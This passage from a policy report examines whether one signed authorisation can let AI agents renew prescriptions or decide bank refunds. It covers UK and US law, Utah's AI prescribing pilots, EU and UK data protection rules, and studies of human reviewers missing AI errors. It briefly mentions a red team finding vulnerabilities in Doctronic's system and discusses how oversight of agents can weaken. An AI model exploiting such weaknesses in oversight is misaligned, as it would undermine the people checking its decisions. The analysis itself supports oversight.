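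A pharmacist and a doctor (or dentist) sign the direction, and someone also signs for the organisation responsible, such as an NHS trust. It must state:

- the period for which it is valid
- the medicine, with its form, strength, dose, route and frequency
- the clinical situation, and which patients qualify or are excluded
- any limit on the quantity supplied at one time
- when to seek a doctor's advice, and how to refer the patient
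- any warnings and follow-up, and what records to keep

This is very close to a class-level mandate, although it does not have to limit the total number of patients. The regulations let the signatories choose how long it is valid, but NICE, which writes guidance for the NHS, recommends no more than three years.

Anyone who supplies a medicine under a direction must belong to a listed profession, such as nursing, pharmacy or paramedicine, and the organisation must authorise them individually in writing. The renewal agent would not qualify because software has no professional registration. A nurse could use an agent to check whether a patient meets the criteria, but the nurse would still have to make the decision and supply the medicine.

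The government relaxed this rule in 2020, when it created national protocols that let trained people from outside the listed professions give Covid and flu vaccines. Ministers could presumably write a similar exception for software, but that would take new regulations, which a trust can't make.

A patient group direction wouldn't cover the renewal agent, because the agent issues prescriptions and a direction doesn't authorise anyone to prescribe. Repeat dispensing is closer to what the hospital wants. A prescriber signs once for up to a year's supply for one patient, and a pharmacy hands it out in instalments. An agent could check the patient's record before each instalment and ask the pharmacist to hold it if a blood test was overdue. The agent would then never authorise a medicine, though staff would have to deal with held instalments quickly.

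### Standing orders and pharmacist agreements

American hospitals use standing orders, written protocols that let staff give defined care to any patient who meets the criteria, without a new order from a doctor. For example, an emergency nurse might give aspirin and start an ECG when a patient arrives with chest pain.

Medicare's rules for hospitals, at 42 CFR 482.24, allow standing orders only if the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them and review them regularly. The orders must follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. The practitioner responsible for the order or for the patient's care must also promptly date, time and authenticate it in the patient's record.

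A standing order lets the nurse act without waiting for the doctor, but the last condition means the doctor must still sign for each patient afterwards. If the renewal agent worked under a standing order, its 3,000 renewals a month would need 3,000 signatures, some of them after the patient had started taking the medicine. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines are an exception, because staff can give them under a hospital policy that physicians have approved.

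The regulation doesn't specify who or what may initiate a standing order. A hospital could argue that its software may place the order when a patient meets the criteria, as long as a practitioner authenticates it. But the practitioner must also comply with state law. The law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most states' medical and pharmacy laws assume a licensed human prescriber.

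A collaborative practice agreement delegates more judgement than a standing order. Nearly every state lets a doctor and a pharmacist agree that the pharmacist may adjust certain drugs, and sometimes start or stop them, under a written protocol. For instance, a pharmacist might raise or lower a patient's warfarin dose after each blood test. This is closer to what an AI agent does, because the pharmacist chooses what to do. But like hospital privileges, the agreement relies on the person's training and licence, so it doesn't transfer easily to software.

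Pharmacists sometimes renew medicines without a doctor too. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of a medicine the patient already takes, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, unless it's a controlled substance. Utah officials cite this rule to defend letting software do something similar.

### Doctronic's renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that let a company test an AI product for a limited time while the state refrains from enforcing certain rules. Doctronic, a health technology company, got the first such agreement for prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but has signatures from October 2025. The pilot began in January 2026.

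To renew a medicine, a patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. Doctronic's system compares this with prescription records from the Surescripts network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new medicine or change a dose.

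The list has about 190 medicines, from antihistamines to blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) defends the list partly because it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo also proposes requiring current laboratory values before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. If those medicines need such tests, the list was less cautious than its defence suggests. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, which treats headaches, from the list.

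Under the original agreement, doctors would check the system in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. This should stop results for low-risk medicines from counting towards riskier ones, but that depends on how the state defines the groups. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban. If the groups follow those classes, easy aspirin renewals could help apixaban advance.

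### Whose name is on the prescription

Each renewal goes out under the name and licence of a doctor who works with the company. According to the state's FAQ, that doctor approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In the later phases, therefore, the protocol authorises renewals as a class.

Under the licensing law in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*, prescribing without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify any reason not to use the treatment can be unprofessional conduct. A doctor who has never assessed the patient would clearly risk breaching that rule. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing has therefore agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice in making these renewals. It has also agreed not to discipline a doctor who relies on the system solely by being the named prescriber,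 provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

The licensing authority has promised not to enforce several licensing standards against Doctronic's named doctor for these renewals, though the standards may still formally apply. Patients can still sue, but the doctor has less reason to fear for their licence than a doctor who approves renewals in an ordinary clinic. The FAQ gives a different impression by assuring the public that named professionals carry responsibility and that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched".

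Civil liability is stronger, at least in the written agreement, which leaves patients' legal remedies in place and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state that arise from its work. Initially, however, the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May, officials proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting these renewals from the cap. The state now reports that its agreements prohibit broad disclaimers and require companies to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI.

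Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy and a member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, notes that courts haven't decided who is liable, mostly because the question hasn't come before them. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient gets paid, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor, the company or both were at fault.

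### The first five months

The first results were fairly encouraging. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. One or the other found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

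At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22. Doctors also disagree with each other, so their disagreement with the system doesn't prove that it was wrong. State officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another.

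The 97% figure is the weaker one because second doctors reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the first doctor's approvals to a second doctor. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If that altered which patients get medicines without seeing a doctor, it would be a material change, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer describe the system in use.

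After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A separate team that tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, and there was no robust evidence yet of benefits to patients. Doctors were still approving every renewal, and Fierce Healthcare reported that they still were seven months into the pilot. These results therefore show how well the system advises doctors, but not yet how safely it renews medicines by itself.

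### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has kept adding pilots. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's system renews some psychiatric medicines but must refer anyone who shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. A doctor checks its first 250 requests. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that August AI, which also renews prescriptions, joined in October 2026, and that the hospital systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's experiment.

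Nolla Health's pilot, which the state approved the same month, goes further by letting an AI assess adults with mild to moderate acne and write their first prescription. The AI may prescribe only a few skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or are breastfeeding. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

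| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and write a first prescription |
| Medicines | About 190 | A short list of skin treatments |
| Doctor approves each one beforehand | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
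| Later checks | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

The state's FAQ describes Nolla's checks differently from the press. According to the FAQ, two independent doctors approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases", with at least 95% agreement and no failure to stop when a patient should have been excluded. Later checks are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. The two accounts may therefore differ on whether a doctor reviews the 150th patient's prescription. The state's version is stricter, and it has the advantage of making the AI's freedom depend on good results as well as the number of cases. Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first reviewer would have fallen short of Nolla's 95% threshold.

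The newer pilot might need fewer checks, even though it is more ambitious, because a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and a patient can stop using the cream. The number of checks should depend on the harm a mistake could do, and even 250 checks can miss a rare error.

### Who can stop a pilot

It is unusually clear who signed the Utah agreements. The directors of the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing signed Doctronic's agreement for the state, and Doctronic's chief executive signed for the company. Nolla's agreement is also between those two state bodies and the company (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Both agreements make clear that the state has not endorsed the product.

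Either the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or Doctronic may end the pilot agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement gives the licensing division no separate right to do this, although the division had to sign before the pilot could start. The named doctor has no such right under the agreement either, but could presumably refuse further use of their licence. A pharmacist can send any single renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and a patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

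Nolla's pilot also has a kind of automatic stop. The company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and a doctor must then review every prescription again. This is a good design for harm that somebody notices, but, as with underpaid refunds, it does little when a treatment fails and nobody notices.

Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026, and the office must decide on any continuation. According to the FAQ, a pilot can get up to two 12-month extensions.

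### What doctors object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. In its view, every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two directors replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They reminded the board that its role was advisory. Their answer was reasonable for April, but it didn't address the objection, because the pilot is meant to remove that doctor later. The board has since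 formed a working group that meets regularly with OAIP to discuss proposals.

National bodies have made the same case. The American College of Physicians opposes renewals without a doctor's review at the time, since a refill request can be when somebody spots a worsening condition. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". In its *Letter to the Utah Department of Commerce*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked Utah to suspend its renewal systems until the state had reviewed whether they were legal and safe. A pharmacist objected in Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, can't take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

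Doctronic's founders answer that missed renewals are dangerous too. Matt Pavelle, its other co-chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that they account for about 30% of the cost of patients not taking their medicines, and that they affect poor, rural and older Americans most. Pavelle has a commercial interest in the product, and the pilot hasn't yet shown that it helps those patients. Still, a fair comparison has to include people who ran out of tablets while waiting for an appointment.

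The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the objections imply. In its May memo, it described clinicians who cover for colleagues and work through queues of requests with limited review of each, and telehealth companies that renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they can't see. But officials conceded in the memo that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. They considered requiring either access to health records or a telehealth appointment, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record the reasons of any who decline.

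Mello thinks most of the medicines on the list are low risk, and worries more that a narrow approval will expand. Utah had about 40 more proposals to assess, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) is more favorable, arguing that a supervised trial can show which steps protect patients and which only cause delay. That is a good reason to run a trial, provided the state is willing to restore a step if removing it turns out badly.

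### Bills for and against AI prescribers

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A company that relies on this signal doesn't have the FDA's permission, and the FDA could still decide to intervene.

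The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill by Representative David Schweikert, would change the federal definition of a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. An AI system could qualify if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill does not establish who is liable when an AI system prescribes badly. It went to a House committee and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which isn't specifically about prescribing, would give AI developers waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

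Some conservatives want states to make such arrangements permanent. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for state politicians, would create an advisory board on "autonomous clinical practice". Utah officials have asked the medical board to help assess several long-term models. One would license AI somewhat like a physician, after FDA-evaluated training and a monitored "digital residency". Another would have AI work in collaborative practice with a physician, much as pharmacists do. Collaborative practice would fit a class-level mandate better, because a doctor would set the limits and could withdraw them.

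Other states are restricting AI in health care instead. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals, but it doesn't directly ban AI from renewing prescriptions, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Nevada's law is stricter but covers only mental health care. It bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, according to the text the California board reproduced for a meeting in April. A system like Legion's, which assesses psychiatric patients before renewing their medicines, would be hard to offer in Nevada.

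### One authorisation for every renewal

Under British law, a patient group direction is a single written authorisation that covers a whole class of patients, but only a registered professional can act under it. An English hospital therefore can't use one to let the renewal agent work alone. A standing order in an American hospital is similarly limited because a practitioner must still sign each patient's record, and state law generally requires a licensed prescriber.

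In Utah, a doctor's protocol can cover every prescription renewal on the list once a pilot reaches its second phase. This is possible only because the state has agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against one company's product for a limited time. An American hospital that built its own renewal agent would need a separate agreement with Utah. In most other states, a medical director's signature on the same protocol would give the agent no legal authority to prescribe.

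## When a person must decide each case, and what that person catches

Like state prescribing laws, some other laws require a person to be involved in individual cases. Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them, and American health insurance rules require a clinician to be responsible for certain refusals. A class-level mandate could satisfy the banking regulators and still break one of these laws. The laws are also based on the assumption that a reviewer will notice when the software is wrong, and researchers have begun to test that assumption.

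### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

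Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court, the CJEU, reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a bank can't simply automate decisions and wait for customers to object. The court decided how far the prohibition reaches in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (CJEU, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data behind her score, it described its method in broad terms, kept the weightings secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

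The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. On those facts, the CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision. It summarised the ruling as prohibiting scoring in principle where banks give the score a determining role in granting credit.

The judgment is awkward for a bank that keeps a clerk in the process mainly so it can call its decisions human. If the clerk refuses nearly everyone the agent recommends refusing, the agent's recommendation may itself count as the decision. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and a court might treat a recommendation made inside one bank differently. Still, an EU bank that relies on its clerks should be able to show that they sometimes disagree with the agent and that their disagreement can change the outcome.

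A lending agent in the EU therefore can't refuse loans under a class-level mandate unless one of the exceptions applies. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must also have a person review the decision for any applicant who asks. It is unclear whether the same rule restricts the refund agent. That agent already passes refusals to staff, so the doubtful cases are those where it pays too little. A shortfall of £18 will be significant for very few customers, but one of £200 might be significant for someone who has nothing else in the account.

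The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. An early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights group. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The existing article applies in the meantime.

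### Britain's right to challenge a decision

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's own version of Article 22, and its new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by automated means if it gives people information about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision.

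The head of customer service's signature on the mandate probably wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance in March. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the ICO's view that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because it happens before there are any real decisions and so can't directly influence a specific outcome. A mandate is also signed before the agent has seen any complaints.

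That wouldn't make the mandate unlawful, but any significant decisions under it would be solely automated and need the four safeguards. This would be true even if a clerk clicked "approve" on every decision. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that, under the draft, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output, and be able to challenge or override it.

The draft excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. That exclusion would probably apply to a program that refunds any fee charged twice on the same day, but not to the refund agent, which reads a complaint and judges whether the fee looks wrong.

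The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that is significant only for certain people. It encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they are confident they can identify those people. The bank could do this by stating in each refund letter that an AI system decided the amount and how to reach a person. The letter would also have to show the fee and the calculation, because a customer who doesn't know that £30 was due has no reason to challenge £12. If 1% of customers contacted a person and each case took 20 minutes, the bank would need about 133 hours of staff time a month, less than one full-time job.

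### Health data changes the answer

The British rules are much stricter when a decision uses "special category" data, which includes health information. An organisation can't fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or there is a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law.

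The renewal agent works almost entirely with health data, and for many patients, whether they get their medicine is surely significant. An English hospital would therefore probably need explicit consent from each patient, with a doctor handling renewals for anyone who declined. That consent would cover only data protection and would not give the agent authority to prescribe.

The bank could run into the same restriction by accident. A customer might explain that a payment was late because of an operation, and the agent might take this into account when deciding the refund. If the refund is significant for that customer, the bank has used health data in a solely automated decision. The safest design sends complaints that mention illness to a clerk, although the agent must still read every complaint to find the ones that do.

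The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In recruitment work with more than 30 employers, the regulator also found that many described their tools as supporting decisions when in practice the tools often made them. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* expected final guidance before the end of 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a bank should keep its arrangements easy to change.

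### Refusing to pay for care

American health insurers face the clearest requirement that a person decide each case. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers insurers and the companies that review requests for them, including any hospital group that does so, but it doesn't govern a hospital's prescribing.

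Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, has a similar federal rule. Before a plan refuses coverage in full or in part on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The federal Medicare agency said in February 2024 guidance that plans may use algorithms to assist but must base the decision on the individual patient. For example, a plan can't end a patient's stay in a nursing facility just because software predicted the patient would be ready to leave.

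A medical director can't authorize these refusals by signing one document that covers every patient who meets certain criteria. Neither rule requires the same review before an insurer agrees to pay. An insurer could therefore let an agent approve a class of requests and send the rest to clinicians, which is how the refund and renewal agents already work.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to monitor the system, decide "in any particular situation" not to use it or to override its output, and stop it safely.

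The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law.

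Article 14 of the AI Act requires individual approval for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification software such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must separately verify each identification before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators evidently chose not to require a check of every case for lending or medical software. A class-level mandate is therefore compatible with the Act if a capable person is watching the agent and can intervene.

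These duties are not in force yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the act and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to credit assessment and the later one to medical devices. Fee refunds are probably not high-risk.

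The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts existing systems from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches a lending agent in November 2027 could benefit from the exemption, but probably not for long. If its supplier replaces the model the following spring, a regulator could well consider that a significant change.

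| Rule | What it covers | Can one mandate cover the class? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant automated decisions in the EU | No, unless an exception applies, usually with later human review on request |
| UK rules, ordinary data | Significant automated decisions | Yes, with later human review on request |
| UK rules, health and other special category data | The same decisions, based even partly on such data | No, unless one of two narrow conditions applies |
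| California's SB 1120 | Insurers' decisions to deny, delay or modify care | No |
| Medicare Advantage | Insurers' refusals on medical necessity | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, with people able to intervene and stop the system |

Whether the two data protection rules cover fee refunds is unclear, because it depends on how significant a refund is to the customer.

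### Fifty refusals at a time

A person can sign off on every case without considering each one. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the American insurer Cigna. Software checked whether a patient's test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch with many others. A former Cigna doctor recalled that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

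Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Refusing to pay after treatment is different from refusing an operation beforehand, but the patient may still get the bill.

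PxDx was a simple matching program, unlike a modern agent, but the case is relevant because each refusal had a doctor's name on it when the effective decision was to refuse whole categories of claim. A single list of the refused tests and diagnoses, signed by one medical director, would have been a more honest record of what was happening. It would also have been easier to challenge, since a regulator could have asked that director to defend it.

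### When reviewers actually read

Cigna's doctors had no time to review anything, so the case shows little about careful reviewers. Experiments with planted errors are more informative.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising primary care doctors to answer patients' messages in a simulated system. The doctors could send, edit or discard replies drafted by AI, and the researchers had put mistakes into four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the mistakes. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The exact rates are uncertain with only 20 participants, but the task was familiar to them.

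Training doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half saw only correct suggestions and scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other half saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. Since their other three cases contained no errors, the effect on the three that did was presumably about twice as large as the overall gap.

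The best evidence on bank staff comes from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In its experiment, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and showed that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

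That result is especially relevant to the refund agent's worst kind of error, which is concentrated in a discontinued account type. A clerk who sees refunds one at a time is unlikely to notice that the same group of customers is always underpaid, but a table of refunds by account type would quickly show the pattern.

The AI Act mentions this tendency to over-rely on AI, known as automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions how the act divides responsibility for reducing the bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness alone may not prevent over-reliance, since the doctors in Pakistan over-relied on AI despite their training.

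### How often people approve what an agent asks

Data from everyday use come mainly from coding agents, which ask the user before editing files or running commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of these requests. That rate could reflect rubber-stamping, but it doesn't prove it. If a refund agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 98% of its refunds, and a reviewer who doesn't read them might approve just as many.

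Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved by choice from approving each action to watching the agent work. However, they were mostly looking at their own code and could see when it broke, whereas a clerk who approves a stranger's refund gets no such feedback.

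The bank would have to plant errors, as the researchers did, to learn whether its clerks are paying attention. It could add 50 wrong refunds a month to the queue, count how many the clerks stop, and cancel the rest before any money moves. That count would help the bank judge whether a 95% approval rate reflects careful review.

### The price of a caught mistake

Reviewing every refund for two minutes takes 1,333 hours a month. At 160 hours each, that requires nine clerks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. There are about 800 mistakes for them to find. If they catch half, each caught mistake takes 3.3 hours of review. If they do no better than the doctors with the flawed drafts, they catch about 267, at five hours each. At £20 an hour, each caught mistake then costs £100, far more than most of the refunds.

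The case for review looks even weaker when the agent improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the clerks still need 1,333 hours, but they have only 80 mistakes to find. Each clerk will read about 500 refunds between mistakes, and few people would read the 499th as carefully as the first.

The hospital's agent handles 3,000 renewals a month, so reviewing each for two minutes takes 100 hours, which is less than a full-time job for one clinician. The clinician might go months without seeing a missed blood test, but would also look for interactions, duplicate prescriptions and patients who sound unwell, and preventing one bleed could justify many hours of review.

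### Regulators' doubts

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. They wanted firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

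Banks had been making a similar case. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that the model was breaking down as AI spread through regulated firms. Firms would like to employ fewer reviewers, so their testimony deserves less weight than the officials', but the experiments mostly support it.

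The officials' position suits a class-level mandate quite well, since a mandate names the person who answers for the process. But the position is not a rule and doesn't override existing ones. Hong Kong's banking supervisor still expects a person to control decisions in the early stage of a customer-facing application, and no central banker can waive a customer's rights under Article 22. The officials' warning was about relying on review of individual outputs, so a bank that dismissed its reviewers and changed nothing else would have misread it.

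### The case for keeping a person

Despite these doubts, reviewers can catch mistakes that other controls miss. The refund agent's spending caps and circuit breakers don't catch underpayments, but even clerks who caught only a third of the mistakes would correct about 267 refunds a month before the letters go out. Doctors in Utah's Doctronic pilot questioned 9% of the renewals the system recommended, so reviewers don't simply approve everything.

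An agent can check the record more thoroughly than a person, but the person can also know things that nobody has written down. A pharmacist may remember that a patient looked confused at the counter last week, and a clerk may have heard that a branch was quoting the wrong fee.

Clerks can stop many more mistakes per hour if the bank chooses which refunds they read. Suppose the agent, or a separate program, picks out the 2,000 refunds most likely to be wrong, and these contain half of the month's 800 mistakes. One in five of the refunds the clerks read is then wrong, which makes it easier to stay alert. At ten minutes each, the work takes 333 hours, a quarter of the time needed to read every refund. If the clerks catch 80% of the mistakes in front of them, they stop 320, four-fifths of the 400 they stop when they read everything and catch half.

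This depends on how well the program picks which cases go to a clerk. If the agent is confident but wrong about discontinued accounts, no clerk will see those refunds. The bank should send some types of case to a clerk regardless of the agent's confidence, including every complaint about an unusual account or from a customer in difficulty.

The clerks might also do better if they worked out the refund before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer, but it gives them something to compare the figure with and keeps them in practice. Without practice, their skills may decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations,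 down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was observational and the patients may have differed, but a bank that expects its clerks to take over the queue when the agent stops should want them to have done the job recently.

For the hospital, the same reasoning supports having a pharmacist approve each renewal of the riskiest medicines, even where the law would let the agent act alone. If 300 of its 3,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners and similar drugs, a pharmacist could spend ten minutes on each, or 50 hours a month in total, and have time to telephone the patients whose records look odd.

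## What a class-level mandate must contain and how it can fail

Pharmacists may still approve blood thinners, and clerks may still read complaints about unusual accounts, but someone has to write and sign a mandate for everything the agents do alone. British regulators have published no template for one, so a bank has to assemble it from proposals written for slightly different purposes.

The shortest test is in an annex to the Mills review, on agents that act for consumers. The test is whether an action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". A bank can apply the same test to its own agent. The mandate is valid if the person who gave the authority was entitled to give it, live if it hasn't expired or been withdrawn, and properly scoped if it covers the action.

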